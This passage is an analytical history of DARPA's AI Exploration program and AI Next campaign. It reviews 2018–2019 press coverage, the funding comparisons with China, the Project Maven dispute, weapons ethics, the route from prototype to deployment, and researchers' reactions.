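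DARPA could argue that it defined the third wave largely by what a system can do, so a statistical model that adapts to context is an early third-wave system, especially if it works with search engines, calculators and programs that check its output. But DARPA also said it was "pushing beyond second-wave machine learning techniques towards contextual reasoning capabilities", which suggests that it expected to need different methods. Much of the progress came instead from training larger networks on more data. DARPA had allowed for this possibility, since Machine Common Sense included deep learning among its methods. The program's plan to gather everyday knowledge from the web also resembled how language models learn more closely than its work on child development did.

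The use of AI within DARPA also grew faster than the plan for a third wave would suggest. By Walker's figures, about a third of the agency's programs used AI in 2018. Highnam later estimated about half, and said research teams had adopted the techniques because "they work best". DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, which covers the period after workshops in summer 2023, gives the share as roughly 70 percent. The three figures may be based on different definitions of AI, but the rise is large.

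DARPA now lists AI Next as complete and says it invested more than $2 billion through the campaign. DARPA's later summary, *AI Next*, counts about 50 new and existing programs in the campaign. That is fewer than the 80 Walker cited, probably because the summary leaves out many programs that only applied AI. The successor, AI Forward, focuses on trustworthiness, including theory that can establish a system's limits and engineering that makes its behavior predictable. DARPA still described its aim as moving beyond the second wave. About 200 people took part in the 2023 workshops, and DARPA used their ideas to choose new AIE topics.

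## How the press, analysts and researchers responded

Trade and technology publications covered AIE in July and August 2018, focusing mainly on its speed and its $1 million awards. In September, general news outlets covered the $2 billion for AI Next. Most mentioned AIE in a sentence or two, or not at all.

### Coverage before and after AI Next

On July 25, Feldman (2018) reported in *DARPA Sets Up Fast Track for Third Wave AI*, on the supercomputing website TOP500, that DARPA would fund research "at up to $1 million a pop" within three months of each call. To illustrate the military motive, he wrote that the Pentagon might not care if Chinese software was better at translating Mandarin, but would care about smarter drones. SlashGear's *DARPA AIE program will explore AI for problem-solving machines* quoted Highnam about getting researchers on contract quickly. Futurism's *DARPA Is Funding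 Research Into AI That Can Explain What It’s “Thinking”* gave more space to explainable AI but called the emphasis on speed "a wise move", given the international race in military AI.

MeriTalk also covered the fast contracting but misread the timetable. It counted three months from July 20, when DARPA published the rules, but the three months start with each new call. It also described AIE as part of the work of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had set up in June to put AI into military use. DARPA had presented AIE as a way to find out whether ideas were feasible, which comes much earlier than military use.

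Defense publications covered the first call, ASKE, in August. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants AI to Take Over the Scientific Process* reported the funding for each phase and described a tool that would more or less act as its own scientist. Daniel Cebul of C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, wrote on August 23 that "the winner" would receive up to $1 million, but DARPA funded several teams.

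Coverage on September 7 and in the following weeks was mostly about the Pentagon's $2 billion investment in AI rather than AIE. AFP's *US military investing $2 bn in 'next generation' artificial intelligence* (2018), Engadget's *Pentagon pledges $2 billion for AI research* (2018) and Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon's $2 billion gamble on artificial intelligence* (2018) did not mention AIE. The Washington Examiner article appeared in October and began with the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. VentureBeat interviewed Brian Pierce, the director of I2O, to promote a conference where he was due to speak, and also left out AIE. MeriTalk mentioned AIE in one sentence, after publishing a whole article about it in July.

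The main exception was Defense One's *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’* (2018), which features long interviews about AIE with Valerie Browning of DSO and John Everett of I2O. Browning said the program had no fixed timeline and that DARPA's staff could propose topics themselves, so "there won't be any shortage of topics." Everett thought the rapid advances of recent years would probably slow, and that any breakthrough was likely to come from research like AIE's. Progress sped up instead, and much of it came from companies that scaled up existing methods.

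Chris Cornillie, an analyst at Bloomberg Government, described AIE's three-month procedure as a feature of AI Next, without naming AIE, and counted the ASKE call among the campaign's solicitations. DARPA had posted the call three weeks before Walker announced AI Next, but a reader of the article would reasonably conclude that the fast awards began with the campaign in September.

### The comparison with China

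Gregory Allen, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called AI Next "a massive deal" in the Washington Post on September 7. He saw it as the first sign that the United States was giving advanced AI the money and seriousness it needed (Harwell, 2018, *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research*). China had been willing to devote billions, he said, "and this is the first time the U.S. has done the same." Engadget repeated his remarks the same day.

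Allen's claim that this was a first is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's budget. DARPA had said the $2 billion would cover existing programs as well as new ones. By Cornillie's count, the Pentagon as a whole expected to spend about $1.9 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2019, almost as much in one year as DARPA was promising over five. He also put the cost of the JAIC, which the Pentagon had announced in June, at $1.7 billion.

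The Chinese side of the comparison is also weak. MeriTalk compared AI Next with three Chinese efforts: $4.5 billion from private investors, a $2.1 billion technology park and a $5 billion development fund. Private investors expect to sell products, and a technology park is partly a construction project, so neither figure is a good match for an American research budget. Allen's point about seriousness has better support, since DARPA's next budget substantially raised its planned spending on AI.

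DARPA officials encouraged high expectations. Everett told CNN that the investment might exceed $2 billion and that the agency thought it could fit two decades of progress into five years, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Going To Spend $2 Billion On AI*.

### Google and Project Maven

Many journalists also connected AI Next with Google's withdrawal from Project Maven three months earlier. Maven was a Pentagon program to develop software that labels objects in video from drones and other aircraft, so intelligence analysts could find potential targets with less work. The algorithms did not choose targets or order strikes, according to a later article by the Center for Public Integrity. Google supplied some of the AI software, and thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract, and a few days later it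 published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Harwell wrote that DARPA was stepping up an "ideological clash with Silicon Valley". Some AI researchers told him that the new money seemed to be a message that someone else would help the military develop AI if Google did not want to. Engadget also mentioned the dispute but wrongly called the program "Google's Project Maven".

DARPA's statements and actions give little support to the idea that AI Next was a rebuke to Google, though the timing made it plausible. In his speech, Walker promised to "build on and leverage" the private sector's work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DARPA would take on problems that were too risky for industry or offered it too little short-term return. Google had little commercial reason to pursue such problems, with or without Maven. DARPA had also planned new AI programs in its February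 2018 budget, before the employees' petition. Cornillie considered the idea of a rebuke and rejected it.

DARPA and Google also stayed in contact. Walker and Highnam met reporters on May 1, 2019, and the Defense Writers Group (2019) published the transcript. Highnam said DARPA was talking to Google about Media Forensics, a program to detect forged images, speech and video. Google had data and experience, and DARPA could offer access to university teams. He said DARPA paid large companies that needed outside money for research, but "Google doesn't seem to need that."

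The researchers' remark fits Maven better. The Center for Public Integrity reported that more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Google's part of the work. Even so, Pentagon officials worried about losing the experts they needed. An internal memo of June 28 warned that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative".

### Weapons, common sense and safety

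On September 8, the Center for Public Integrity (2018) published an article with the technology website The Verge that described AI Next as the military's largest investment to date in AI for weaponry. The article compared the program's $2 billion with the roughly equal sum the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project, but added that the earlier sum would be about $28 billion after inflation, which makes AI Next about a fourteenth of the size. Two sentences near the end mentioned AIE as one of the channels for the new money.

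"Weaponry" was too narrow a description, because several of the areas DARPA had listed, such as lower power consumption, would be useful well beyond weapons. But some of DARPA's AI work did relate to weapons. In his 2019 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Highnam listed "construction of dynamic kill-chains" among the projects in which DARPA was applying AI. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He also wrote of unmanned systems that would carry out critical missions "with high degrees of autonomy".

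Answering a reporter's question at the Defense Writers Group event, Walker said a human being should make any lethal decision, though not necessarily from on board the weapon. Highnam said DARPA did not yet have an ethics panel for AI like the one that advises its biological research. Walker described a two-hour session on ethics at the agency's AI colloquium that March as a first step.

The Center for Public Integrity also quoted two experts whose views were closer to DARPA's own. One of them, Ron Brachman, had managed the agency's AI programs for three years, ending in 2005. He said, "We probably need some gigantic Manhattan Project" to build an AI system as competent as a three-year-old. Researchers had built expert systems, capable robots and image recognition, he said, but common sense remained "quite elusive". Brachman spoke earlier in the symposium, before Walker announced AI Next,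 so he was not judging the campaign. His remarks supported DARPA's choice of problem but suggested that $2 billion, spread over many programs, might be far too little to solve it.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on AI at the Pentagon in 2013, worried that algorithms that cannot adapt to a complicated world might malfunction unpredictably, which would matter much more in a weapons system than in a Google search. He said senior leaders and troops would be more likely to want AI systems that could prove they were using common sense.

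DARPA had made much the same argument, since one of the campaign's three aims was to understand existing AI well enough to guarantee its performance. But Horowitz's second point complicates the first, because research that makes AI safer also removes a reason for commanders to hold back, and so could lead to wider use of autonomous weapons. Whether safer AI would reduce the harm depends on how much more often the military would use these weapons. Neither DARPA nor Horowitz tried to estimate that.

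### From prototype to military use

Amir Husain, chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, made the criticism that bears most closely on AIE, although he did not mention the program. He told Cornillie that the Pentagon was awarding small prototype contracts through bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for buying commercial technology, but that "the ability to connect these projects with large scale field deployment is broken." He also ranked the Pentagon's purchasing system as a bigger threat to the country than Russia or China.

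Husain's company stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more from firms that had built prototypes. The company had earned about $795,000 from a DIU project to help Air Force leaders compare the likely results of their decisions.

He did have some evidence. Of the dozens of companies that had worked with DIU, only two had received multimillion-dollar awards to move from prototype to production. One apparent success had also failed. In February 2018, the Pentagon gave REAN Cloud a fast-track award worth $950 million, then cut it to $65 million a month later after competitors complained. It revoked the award in May, when the Government Accountability Office upheld a protest from the software company Oracle. Cornillie wrote that officials then became reluctant to make such production awards. AIE projects had the same legal route from a prototype to a production contract.

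A DARPA spokesperson told Cornillie that most of the $2 billion would go to basic and applied research. That is a fair defense of AIE, because Husain's complaint was about prototypes that were supposed to be nearly ready for use. The natural next step for a successful AIE project was a larger research program, as happened with ASKE. But the reply also supports part of Husain's point, and Cornillie took it as a sign that the campaign would do little to help the Pentagon put working prototypes into service.

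Highnam hoped the JAIC would do that job. In March 2019, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was "really happy" to have the center as a partner for engineering, deployment and maintenance, because he expected it to make moving technology into practice easier. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, was more cautious at the same hearing. He said his staff and DARPA were in early discussions about when a technology would be ready to hand over, but "we don't have programs identified yet."

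DIU had moved further. Its director, Michael Brown, told the senators that his office was working with the JAIC on a production contract that any of the armed services could use. DIU aimed to sign contracts with companies within 60 days, a month faster than AIE, and to field a prototype within two years. It could do so partly because it started with products that already worked commercially. Highnam described a longer route for DARPA's research in National Defense magazine's *DARPA’s ‘AI Next’ Program Bearing Fruit*. Companies would turn the research into commercial products, and the Defense Department would then "buy back" the results.

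### How researchers responded

DARPA's spending gives some idea of how researchers responded. In March 2019, Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee that DARPA had completed six rounds of AIE and invested "on the order of $45 million", with "tremendous uptake from the research community". At a Defense Writers Group event on May 1, he said that awards were "getting up to about $50 million since September", a figure that National Defense reported in July.

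The March figure averages $7.5 million a round. Since no award could exceed $1 million, DARPA must have made at least 45 awards by then, or seven or eight a round, and about 50 by May. The true number could be much higher. If Highnam counted only first-phase money, and every round had the same $300,000 limit as ASKE, $45 million would have paid for at least 150 projects.

DARPA had launched nearly 30 AIE topics by late 2021. At the average of $7.5 million each, they would have cost about $225 million, a little over a tenth of the campaign's $2 billion.

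All these figures come from DARPA, and Highnam gave them in round numbers without listing the awards. They measure what DARPA spent, which is only indirect evidence of demand. Judging the "tremendous uptake" would require knowing how many teams applied and how many DARPA turned down.

There is even less evidence on who applied. Highnam told reporters in May that there was "huge interest in the research community" and pointed to the appeal of quick funding for graduate students. According to *DARPA's 'AI Next' Program Bearing Fruit*, he had also told the Senate hearing that small businesses were keen on the awards. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 50 percent of DARPA's AI research money in fiscal 2018 went to industry, 14 percent to small businesses and a third to universities, but that fiscal year ended a month before the first AIE projects were due to start.

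Independent comment from AI researchers was scarce. The clearest reaction from named academics appeared in a CU Boulder publicity article, *CU engineering well positioned for DARPA’s new push on artificial intelligence*, published on September 17, 2018. Martha Palmer, a professor of linguistics and computer science, said the news was especially welcome to new faculty members because they could quickly start working with a DARPA program manager on a specific topic and expect results soon. Brad Hayes, who directed a robotics laboratory at the university, was "particularly excited" by how closely the campaign matched his research.

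Both had reason to be enthusiastic, since they hoped their university would win some of the money. But Palmer usefully identified a group that DARPA had not singled out in July. A new professor with no record of running large defense projects would find it easier to compete for a short study than for a multi-year program. However, the article came out on the day ASKE proposals were due, so anyone who first learned of AIE from it had to wait for a later call.

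Other university offices treated AIE as a funding opportunity and offered no opinion of it. The University of Houston relayed DARPA's description almost word for word, and the University of Iowa (2018) posted a link to the AI Next announcement. SSTI, which alerts its members to research funding, called AIE "a core element" of the campaign. There is no known discussion of AIE from that time in the main AI forums and newsletters, or on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States.

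The trade press covered AIE again in August 2019, when DARPA renewed the rules. C4ISRNET (2019) reported that several award opportunities were available, although DARPA had to issue a separate call before anyone could apply. Like the previous summer's coverage, the article focused on the $1 million awards and the simplified contracts.
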